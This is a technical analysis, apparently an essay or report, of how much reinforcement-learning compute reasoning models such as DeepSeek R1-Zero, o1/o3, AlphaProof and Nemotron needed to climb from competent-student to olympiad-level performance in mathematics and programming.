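DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, according to the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper. That is about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at the company's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining V3 took about 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours, so R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.8% as many GPU-hours.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP was about 20% of the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP spent on pretraining. The calculation was

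8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP

DeepSeek hadn't yet published how many questions and answers it used per training step, so Epoch AI took the numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project and named them as its largest source of uncertainty. Those numbers gave 65,536 answers per step, 128 times the true number of 512.

The hardware's limits confirm that the estimate was too high. According to Epoch AI, an H800 has a theoretical maximum of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at low numerical precision. At that rate, 512 of them would have performed about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 198 hours, which is less than the estimate, and real training runs fall far below the maximum.

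With the published settings, the first 8,200 steps generated about 17 billion tokens. If answers averaged 10,000 tokens after that, which is a guess, the whole run generated about 28 billion. Epoch AI's method, allowing for the extra attention compute that longer answers need, gives a total of about 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of pretraining. The 20% estimate is about 60 times too high as a share of FLOP, but only five times too high as a share of GPU-hours.

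RL's share of GPU-hours is larger than its share of computation because RL used the processors much less efficiently. Pretraining ran at about 23% of the processors' theoretical speed, while R1-Zero's RL stage ran at about 2%, based on the figures above. Epoch AI had considered a figure of around 5% for RL and thought it unrealistically low.

A likely cause is waiting for the longest answers. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192 and used each batch for 16 training steps, so the 198-hour run needed 650 batches, averaging 18 minutes each. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek served R1 to customers at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer that filled the original limit of 32,768 tokens would take 11 minutes, and one that filled the later limit would take 22. If every batch contained an answer that filled the limit in force at the time, generating those answers would take about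 143 of the 198 hours, and many processors would be idle for much of that time. DeepSeek used a technique that speeds up long answers, so the real delay may have been shorter.

This inefficiency probably varied during the run, which makes the width harder to measure. If the longest answer determined how long each step took, steps before the limit changed all took about the same time, even as the average answer grew. The width in GPU-hours would then be close to the width in steps, which was about 0.8, compared with about 1.5 in FLOP. DeepSeek's reports don't break the 198 hours down by step, so the width in GPU-hours could be anywhere between those two values.

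If every training step cost the same, R1-Zero reached the average entrant's score after about $25,000 of compute and the olympiad mark after about $160,000. If cost was proportional to the number of tokens, the figures would be about $5,000 and $120,000. Both estimates exclude staff, failed experiments and pretraining, which would cost $5.3 million at the same hourly price. Reaching the olympiad mark added about 2–3% to the GPU-hours already spent on the model.

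### The same method on smaller models

DeepSeek also ran RL on smaller pretrained models, but its early attempts with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gain on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and failed to use the extra reasoning.

The company later trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps, with the same number of questions and answers per step as R1-Zero and the original length limit. The model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, which is above the low mark but far below the high one. R1-Zero needed fewer steps to reach the high mark. Qwen2-Math-7B, a smaller model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, still below the average entrant's score.

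Neither of these runs has a measurable width for the full range. They show that R1-Zero's width depends on starting from a strong pretrained model and doesn't apply to RL in general. A developer with a weaker model could use many more orders of magnitude of RL compute and still not reach 73%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the models' pretraining data also differed.

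### Borrowed solutions

Many open developers fine-tune their model on solutions written by an existing reasoning model, a technique called distillation, and then either apply RL or skip it. The new model learns from these solutions how to check its work and try other approaches. The existing model learned those habits through RL, and the compute used for that training isn't counted in the new model's RL compute.

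DeepSeek's experiments show how large this effect can be. The company trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with RL and fine-tuned another on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The fine-tuned copy scored 72.6%, almost exactly the high mark, with no RL of its own. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% after the same fine-tuning. If we counted only the RL compute used on the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model itself, it would seem to have reached olympiad level without any.

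Before R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek rewrote several thousand of R1-Zero's solutions in a more readable style and fine-tuned V3-Base on them. Fine-tuning alone brought the model to 59.0%, well above the average entrant, and the first RL stage raised it to 74.0%.

DeepSeek used that model to generate several hundred thousand more solutions, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on these and other examples. The copy scored 78.1% before its own RL, and a second RL stage of 1,700 steps added only 1.7 points.

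R1's training used 41,000 GPU-hours, less than half as many as R1-Zero's, and ended with a slightly higher score. This doesn't show that the climb needs much less RL than R1-Zero used, because the 41,000 hours leave out R1-Zero's 101,000 and the 5,000 spent preparing examples. Including them brings the total to 147,000, about 3.6 times as much. R1's RL width can't be measured, because both of its RL stages began above the low mark.

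A developer who can download another model's solutions doesn't have to repeat the original RL, so the smaller figure fairly describes the compute that developer used. But an estimate of how much RL first produced the ability has to count the RL behind the borrowed solutions at least once.

Even R1-Zero may have benefited a little from other models' output. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text to V3-Base's pretraining data, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It also believes that the mathematics and code in the data exposed V3-Base to a large amount of worked reasoning, which would have given RL better attempts to reward from the start.

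The run on Qwen2-Math-7B partly tested this. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before o1 existed, so its pretraining data can't have included o1's answers. RL still raised its score well above the 7.9% achieved by Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore improve reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model. The result doesn't show how quickly V3-Base would have improved without the OpenAI text, because the smaller model never reached the range in question.

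### Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning

Epoch AI estimated the RL compute of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. The Nvidia model has 253 billion parameters and scores about as well as R1 and o1 on benchmarks. Nvidia reported that its RL stage took 140,000 H100 GPU-hours.

| Model | AIME 2024 before RL | AIME 2024 after RL | RL used | Source of borrowed solutions |
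|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 15.6% | 77.9% | 101,000 H800-hours | None intended |
| R1, first RL stage | 59.0% | 74.0% | Part of 41,000 H800-hours | R1-Zero |
| R1, second RL stage | 78.1% | 79.8% | Part of the same 41,000 | R1's first RL stage |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RL only | – | 47.0% | Over 10,000 steps | None added |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 72.6% | No RL | None | R1 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, RL only | – | 22.3% | About 10,000 steps | None added |
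| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | – | – | 140,000 H100-hours | R1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | – | – | About 4 × 10^19 FLOP | o3-mini |

The RL compute reported for a distilled model, such as Phi-4, can be misleading. Phi-4's RL stage lasted only 90 steps, while R1-Zero, with the same number of answers per step, needed about 1,300 to match the average AIME entrant. Microsoft could stop so early because it had already fine-tuned the model on solutions from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. A full count of the RL compute would have to include o3-mini's, which isn't public.

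Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL stage used at least as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, even though Nvidia had first fine-tuned the model on R1's solutions. Developers who start with another model's solutions evidently don't always use less compute for RL. Some use the better starting point to aim for a higher score or a wider range of skills.

Epoch AI converted Nvidia's 140,000 GPU-hours into about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming that the processors ran at 30% of their theoretical speed, which is typical of pretraining. At the rate implied by R1-Zero's run, about 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour, the total would be 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Nvidia may have used its hardware more efficiently than DeepSeek did, so the true figure could lie between the two.

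These corrections affect Epoch AI's 2025 argument about how far RL could grow. Epoch AI cited R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra as two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of RL, and concluded that reasoning training was probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, which exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The R1-Zero run used closer to 10^22 FLOP, which put it four orders of magnitude behind. At the time, RL therefore probably had room for about one more tenfold increase than Epoch AI's figures suggested before it would match the largest runs.

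## Finished models compared by programming rating and olympiad medal

The training curves from OpenAI and DeepSeek give widths for mathematics only. The main evidence for programming is the ratings of finished models, and for proof-writing it is their olympiad medals. Each finished model is a single point on a curve, and two points give an RL width only if we know how much RL compute separates them and nothing else changed between them. OpenAI's programming ratings come closest to meeting those conditions.

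### Codeforces ratings from GPT-4o to o3

The table combines ratings from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* with the single-attempt AIME scores that OpenAI published for three of the same models. The model o1-ioi is the version of o1 that OpenAI trained further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).

| Model | Codeforces rating | Human percentile | AIME 2024 |
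|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | 9.3% |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd | 44.6% |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th | 74.4% |
| o1-ioi | 1,807 | 93rd | – |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2,092 | 96th | – |
| o1-ioi, full selection strategy | 2,214 | 98th | – |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2,724 | 99.8th | – |

OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and the programming rating rose by 1,051 points. At that rate, going from the low mark of 1,250 to the high mark of 2,000 would take about five times as much RL compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. In orders of magnitude, that is a third of the width on OpenAI's AIME charts.

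The slope is probably too steep, because o3's rating is partly due to how its submissions were selected. OpenAI generated 1,162 programs for each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose up to ten to submit. o3 solved just over 70 of the 102 test problems this way. Submitting ten random programs per problem would have solved about 62, based on OpenAI's listed success rates for each problem. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the scoring function still ranked a correct one first.

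It is unclear whether o1's rating also benefited from selection. OpenAI's full selection strategy raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points with no further training. If selection accounts for a similar number of points in o3's lead over o1, RL and everything else added about 640 points, and the width becomes 1.2 orders of magnitude.

As on the AIME chart, o3's extra inference compute would make RL look more effective than it was. But the rating belongs to an early checkpoint, which may have had less RL than the finished o3. If so, that would make RL look less effective.

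The lower part of the range looks very different. o1-preview's rating is almost exactly at the low mark, so the gain from o1-preview to o1 covers more than half of the distance to 2,000. OpenAI hasn't published o1-preview's RL compute, but it described the model as an early version of o1, and AIME scores give a rough estimate of the compute gap between them. If both models lie on the training curve in OpenAI's charts, which gains about 16 points per order of magnitude of compute, the rise in AIME score from 44.6% to 74.4% took about 1.9 orders of magnitude. The Codeforces rating rose by 415 points between the two models, or about 220 per order of magnitude. At that rate, the full 750 points would take 3.4 orders of magnitude.

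Adding the two stretches gives a more sensible RL width for programming of 2.2 to 2.4 orders of magnitude. Going from o1-preview to o1 takes 1.9 orders, and the remaining 327 rating points to the high mark take another 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how much of o3's gain came from selection. The total is close to the 2.0 to 2.3 orders measured on AIME, but this agreement is weak support because most of the programming figure comes from the AIME curve.

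### How OpenAI calculates a rating

OpenAI entered its models in simulated versions of past contests. For o3, it used 12 contests held from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the model's training data and all open to the site's stronger division. A problem counted as solved if any of ten submissions passed the full set of tests.

Codeforces awards fewer points for slower solutions, which would favour a model that can work on every problem at once. OpenAI reduced this advantage by giving o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. Adding up the scores gives the model's place in each contest. OpenAI then looked for the rating R that makes those places most likely, given the ratings of the human contestants. Under the Elo system, the chance of finishing ahead of a contestant with rating R_j is

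P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R) / 400))

OpenAI checked that the method recovers the known ratings of people from their contest results.

Before OpenAI published these details, the Codeforces user raoxj (2024) had worked out how such a rating could mislead. *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* considers a model that solves every problem within its ability in the first minute. In contests restricted to the stronger division, that model could perform at about 2,727, the rating OpenAI had announced for o3, without solving any problem of that difficulty. It would need to solve problems rated 1,600 to 1,700 every time and have a 60–80% chance of solving those rated 2,100 to 2,400.

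The median-score rule addresses most of this objection for o3. It solved some very hard problems, including one rated 3,400, but failed one rated only 2,000, so its abilities are evidently more uneven than a single rating suggests.

A width is a difference between ratings, so a bias that raises every model's rating by the same amount would cancel out. A change of procedure between models would still affect the width, so the uncertainty about selection for o1 matters more here than o3's exact rating.

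### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek rated R1 at each stage of its training. Guo and colleagues report these ratings alongside scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems.

| Stage | Codeforces rating | Human percentile | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 1,444 | 80th | 77.9% | 50.0% |
| R1 after first fine-tuning | 1,534 | 85th | 59.0% | 57.5% |
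| R1 after first RL stage | 1,687 | 91st | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| R1 after second fine-tuning | 1,746 | 92nd | 78.1% | 64.6% |
| Finished R1, after second RL stage | 2,029 | 96th | 79.8% | 65.9% |

The two RL stages account for 436 of the 585 rating points between R1-Zero and R1. The second stage added 283 points but barely changed the AIME and LiveCodeBench scores, and Guo and colleagues describe its benefits for code and mathematics as marginal. The rating gain seems more than marginal, since a 283-point lead would put the finished model ahead of the previous version in about 84% of contests. The rating may have jumped because the model solved a few more problems in the contests DeepSeek used, or the second stage may have improved something that matters more in a contest than on LiveCodeBench.

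As with R1's AIME scores, these stages can't be used to measure an RL width, because all of them are above the low mark. The whole project used about 1.5 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero alone, so dividing the 585 points by that increase anyway would give an absurd slope of about 3,600 points per order of magnitude.

Mathematics and programming also improved at different rates. R1-Zero scored higher than o1 on AIME but was 229 points behind it on Codeforces. A model can reach the high mark in one subject while well short of it in the other, so the compute needed to go from the low mark to the high mark on AIME isn't a reliable estimate for programming.

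### The 2024 informatics olympiad

OpenAI tested o1-ioi under real contest rules at the 2024 IOI, which gives contestants ten hours for six problems. The model scored 213 out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile.

Each IOI problem has subtasks that earn points separately. OpenAI generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on model-written test inputs, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It then scored each group and submitted programs from the highest-scoring groups, up to the limit of 50 per problem. Submitting 50 random programs per problem would have earned 156 points on average.

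When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362.14 with no selection strategy, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model could already write programs good enough for gold, but it couldn't reliably identify them under contest rules.

OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions. It generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most inference compute. This much simpler procedure scored 395.64. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of a faster one, so RL replaced part of what OpenAI's engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

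At a fixed submission limit, roughly a tenfold increase in RL compute separates the middle of the IOI field from a gold medal. OpenAI used the later of its two o3 checkpoints here, with fresher training data, so RL may not account for all of the improvement. The range also begins above the high mark used for Codeforces, and it covers the progress from olympiad contestant to medallist rather than the earlier progress from competent student to contestant.

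### Why a rating and a percentage give different slopes

With the tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3, the straight line through OpenAI's AIME chart rises from about 73% to 88%, and the Codeforces rating rises by 1,051 points.

The ceiling on AIME scores, which ratings don't have, doesn't fully explain that contrast. In the Elo formula, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so

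one unit of log-odds = 400 / ln(10) ≈ 174 rating points

Going from 73% to 88% on AIME adds 1.0 unit of log-odds, which corresponds to only 174 rating points. This conversion is rough and probably underestimates the gain. AIME mixes easy and hard problems, and extra skill changes little on problems the model always or never solves. A programming contest combines several problems, so a small advantage on each becomes a larger advantage in the final placings.

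The two skill ranges may not be equally long. By the same conversion, going from 38% to 73% on AIME is a gain of about 260 rating points, while the Codeforces marks are 750 points apart. Even if RL improved both subjects at the same rate, there would be no reason to expect the two ranges to take the same amount of compute.

Some evidence suggests that ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of RL compute. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated Elo ratings from these wins. The ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax with each tenfold increase in compute. A line fitted to smaller runs predicted the ratings of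 runs with up to a hundred times as much compute, but the average game score was much harder to extrapolate.

These slopes are close to the estimate of 220 points between o1-preview and o1, but the match is not evidence about language models. The number of rating points per order of magnitude depends on how much luck a game involves and how the agents differ, and these agents had no pretraining. The study supports using a rating to extend a curve past the point where a percentage would flatten. Zheng and colleagues caution that some RL environments may not follow such a law.

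### AlphaProof and its training compute

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is one of the few systems with olympiad medals that have a published figure for RL compute. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests next steps, and a search program explores the most promising sequences.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof was trained. A separate language model translated about a million mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and its network learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. Even a translation that didn't match the original problem was useful, because AlphaProof could still practise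 on it.

The main RL run used about 80,000 TPU-days, or days of computation on one of Google's AI processors. That is roughly 19 times as many chip-hours as R1-Zero's RL, though the chips differ. Translating the problems beforehand took another 100,000 TPU-days.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three problems and a companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, which earned a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People translated the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days.

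During those days, AlphaProof generated hundreds of thousands of variations of each difficult problem and trained on them with RL before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues measured how much this helped on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems.

| Compute per problem | Method | IMO problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | RL on variations of the problem | 53.9% |
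| 500 TPU-days | RL on variations of the problem | 58.3% |

From the first row to the last, compute per problem rises by 5.6 orders of magnitude and the solve rate by 25 points, or about 4.5 points per order of magnitude. At the largest budget, the whole benchmark used about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main RL run. Most of that was RL compute in the ordinary sense, but it was used on particular test problems after general training had ended. It therefore belongs with the compute used to answer questions, and adding it to training compute would badly distort an RL width.

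Hubert and colleagues also plot solve rates during the main run, and all of the rates rose as training continued. The curves have no useful point that marks a competent student's level, because an average AIME entrant would probably solve very few IMO problems and so have a solve rate near zero. AlphaProof therefore shows how much RL compute one route to a silver medal took, but not how many orders of magnitude more that is than a competent student's level would need.

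### Gold-level results in 2025

A year later, general language models writing in ordinary English overtook AlphaProof. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at IMO 2025 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Neither company published how much RL compute its model used.

DeepSeek published its method a few months later. R1-Zero's reward depends on a known final answer, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning. Many olympiad problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. They also trained a second model to check whether the faults were real, because the verifier could otherwise earn its reward by inventing faults and still giving the right score.

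The model that writes the proofs then received a reward based on two scores:

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the model's own assessment of the proof)

A badly formatted answer receives no reward. The second term rewards a model for marking its own proof as flawed when it is, which helps in later attempts to repair the proof.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results needed a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues name GRPO as the RL algorithm but give no figure for RL compute.

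Search alone can raise a model's score from far below gold to gold level. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) changed only how they used three existing models. When the best of 32 solutions was selected, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. With prompts that made each model repeatedly check and revise its work, all three solved five of the six problems. Placing these models on an RL curve by their medals would therefore wrongly attribute a gain of about 45 to 65 percentage points to additional training.

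### The 2026 olympiad and the current frontier

Nvidia has released the fullest account of a system from the 2026 olympiad, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The team started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters that uses 55 billion for each token. They made two specialist versions, one by RL on proofs and one by fine-tuning on proofs written by another company's model. The combined system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold threshold.

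The RL run used 1,088 GPUs, and each training step used 2,048 attempts of up to 131,072 tokens. The published figure of about 4,800 GPU-hours covers the competition itself, not the RL run. Even a full total for the run wouldn't show how much compute it takes to get from competent student to olympiad level, because the starting model could already solve many olympiad problems.

Moshkov and colleagues compared extra RL with extra search on 30 test problems worth 210 points. On proofs that the system had accepted after one round, the original model scored 34 and the RL version scored 47. Seven more rounds of search raised those scores to 145 and 152. Including the best remaining proof for each unsolved problem brought the final scores to 162 and 180. Each version also judged its own proofs, so these gains partly reflect better checking, but search contributed far more than the additional RL.

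| System | Olympiad result | Published RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28/42, IMO 2024 | 80,000 TPU-days for AlphaProof's main run |
| Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's language models | 35/42 each, IMO 2025 | None |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 5 of 6 problems, IMO 2025 | None |
| Three existing models with repeated checking | 5 of 6 problems each, IMO 2025 | No RL added |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra system | 30/42, IMO 2026 | Hardware and batch size |
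| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42/42, IMO 2026 | None |

None of these medals can be used to calculate an RL width, because most lack a compute figure and all depend on both training and a search whose size varies greatly between systems.

Recent olympiad results do show how much the best models have improved. At IMO 2026, dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, became the first AI model to earn a perfect score. Chen notes that it was the lightest of the three models in its family. Huawei also reported a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned one. In a separate test by the investor Deedy Das, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI all scored a perfect 42 on the same problems.

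Frontier models of late 2026 are therefore well past the range from average AIME entrant to olympiad qualifier. OpenAI's o1 reached the upper AIME mark in September 2024, and both R1 and o3 had passed a Codeforces rating of 2,000 by early 2025. The widths from those models describe progress that the leading developers have already made. Measuring that progress again requires a model that still scores below the lower AIME mark and a training run in which only the RL compute changes.

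## Controlled experiments on reinforcement-learning compute alone

The cleanest way to isolate RL compute is to train one model with one method and change only the length of the run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero's RL but on newer chips.

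Their results mostly agree with OpenAI's charts when both are measured in points gained per order of magnitude of RL compute. They appear to conflict because each mathematics run made most of its progress within about one order of magnitude, while the o3 chart implies three for the climb to 85%.

### How the runs worked

Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on worked solutions that included the reasoning, so it could already produce long reasoning when RL began. They then used RL to train it on about 53,000 mathematics problems. In the standard setup, each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts apiece, and each attempt allowed 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the written solution. If the reasoning neared its limit, the software inserted an instruction to stop and answer.

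The researchers kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of these, and the share of correct attempts became one point on the curve. Scores on a test this large vary much less by chance than scores on AIME, which has 30 problems a year, so they are better for fitting curves. But no group of students has taken the test, so there are no student scores to show where the competent and olympiad levels fall on it.

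### The fitted curve

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each run:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R is the share of held-out problems the model solves at that point. R_0 is the share it solved before RL. A is the asymptote, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute, so A − R_0 is the most the run can gain. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. B controls how steeply the curve climbs around C_mid.

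The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. Scores rise quickly in that period and don't yet follow the S-curve. Khatri and colleagues repeated one run three times to see how much the results vary by chance. The asymptote varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, in which the remaining distance to the asymptote shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, but a power law worked badly here. When fitted to the longest run's data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-curve gave 0.645 from the same data, and the run leveled off at about 0.65.

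### From steepness to width

Let f be the fraction of its possible gain that a run has made. The formula for R gives

f = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

and solving for compute gives

C = C_mid × (f / (1 − f))^(1/B)

At 90% of the gain, f / (1 − f) is 9, and at 10% it is 1/9. Dividing one amount of compute by the other removes C_mid:

C_90 / C_10 = 81^(1/B)

width from 10% to 90% = log10(81) / B = 1.91 / B

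A method that reaches every score with a tenth of the compute therefore has the same width, because only its C_mid is smaller.

Khatri and colleagues report a B of 2.01 for ScaleRL, their best combination of methods, which corresponds to a width of 0.95 orders of magnitude. Replacing its loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model, with an older one lowers B to 1.77 and raises the width to 1.08. Both values of B come from a second round of fitting that gave every run the same average asymptote, so that B would reflect speed alone. When ScaleRL has its own asymptote, its B is 1.92 and its width is 0.99.

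The table shows the same calculation for other runs. Scout is Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token.

| Run | A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Width from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.99 |
| 8B, answer limit of 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 1.01 |
| 8B, batch of 512 attempts | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 1.08 |
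| 8B, batch of 2,048 attempts | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 1.16 |
| 8B trained on both subjects: mathematics | 0.595 | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.93 |
| 8B trained on both subjects: programming | 0.615 | 1,675 | 1.09 | 1.75 |

The standard run's curve reaches 10% of the gain at about 800 GPU-hours, before the fitted range begins, so its width depends partly on compute that the fit excluded. The run with a batch size of 2,048, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, is a better guide because its 10% and 90% points, at about 3,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours, are both within the measured range.

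In the run on both subjects, programming took nearly twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as mathematics to cover the same fraction of its gain. Both curves come from the same model and the same GPU-hours, so neither the model nor the amount of compute can explain the difference. This is another reason not to apply a width measured on mathematics to programming.

### What raises the ceiling and what only changes the speed

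Khatri and colleagues tested many design choices to see which ones raised the asymptote and which only changed B or C_mid.

The most striking result concerned numerical precision. One group of GPUs writes the attempts and another updates the model. Because the two groups run different software, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the update depends on the ratio between those probabilities. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers reduces the mismatch. In the early tests, this raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer using the lower-precision version would have seen a limit caused by rounding error and concluded that no amount of RL compute could reach 0.55.

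Raising the answer-length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 also lifted the asymptote from 0.610 to 0.645, but it slowed progress, more than quadrupling C_mid. The larger batch had almost the same effect. At a small compute budget, both changes would have appeared to hurt performance. Reducing the batch to 512 made no clear difference, since its asymptote is within 0.02 of the standard run's.

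Increasing model size raised the asymptote most, to 0.710 for Scout. Scout beat the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of that model's RL compute, not counting the compute used to pretrain either model.

Other choices mainly affected speed. They included how to average the loss across answers, how to scale the advantages, and whether to penalise long answers. Training also became more efficient when the GPUs that write attempts received each update immediately instead of waiting for a whole batch to finish.

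Whether a component affects the ceiling or only the speed depends on the rest of the method. Khatri and colleagues also removed components one at a time from the finished ScaleRL, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The asymptotes stayed within the margin of error, even without the precision fix or the newer loss function. With Scout, however, removing the precision fix hurt performance. A component may therefore raise the ceiling of a fragile method but do little for a sound one.

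Some methods broke down before their curves leveled off. In Khatri and colleagues' version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers hit the length limit. With the standard batch size, training usually deteriorated once 10–15% of answers were cut off. The S-curve describes runs that remain stable, which a developer can't assume in advance.

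### The AIME curve

Khatri and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter model and Scout on AIME 2024 during training. Both models' scores rose steadily with RL compute, and Scout scored substantially higher. The researchers plotted these results but gave no fitted values of A, B or C_mid, so the widths in the table describe the held-out problems and not the improvement from average entrant to olympiad qualifier.

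The held-out curve isn't a reliable substitute for the AIME curve. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out score was still rising.

### RL on models of different sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked how the effect of RL compute depends on the size of the model. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on 500 others from the same source. Their measure was the share of problems the model got wrong, L, which they fitted with a power law:

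log L = −k × log C + E

E is a constant for each model size. The exponent k, which measures how quickly errors fall, grows with the number of parameters N but levels off:

k = K_max / (1 + N_0 / N)

One fit for the base models gives a K_max of 0.135 and an N_0 of 13.1 billion parameters. At 72 billion parameters, k is 0.114, so each tenfold increase in RL compute removes about 23% of the remaining errors. One such increase would raise a model's score from 38% to 52%, and this 14-point gain is close to the slope of OpenAI's charts.

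When errors follow a power law, gains shrink as the score improves. Starting from 73%, the same model would gain only 6 points from the next tenfold increase in compute. Going from 38% to 73% would take about 3.2 orders of magnitude more compute at 72 billion parameters and 7.7 at 7 billion. These figures extend the curves well beyond the data, since even the best base model finished at 61%. The human marks also don't apply to Tan and colleagues' test. Still, the figures show that the increase in compute needed can depend strongly on the model.

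These widths may be large partly because Tan and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, about half the length R1-Zero's answers had reached by step 8,000. Their curves are therefore closer to a measurement with thinking time held fixed.

The choice of pretrained model mattered, as well as its size. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models just as closely, but with a K_max of 0.089. Even a very large Llama model would need about 4 orders of magnitude more compute for an improvement that a very large Qwen model would make with 2.7. Tan and colleagues treat the shared formula as evidence that RL scales in the same way across model families. That may be true of the curve's shape, but the amount of compute required differs greatly.

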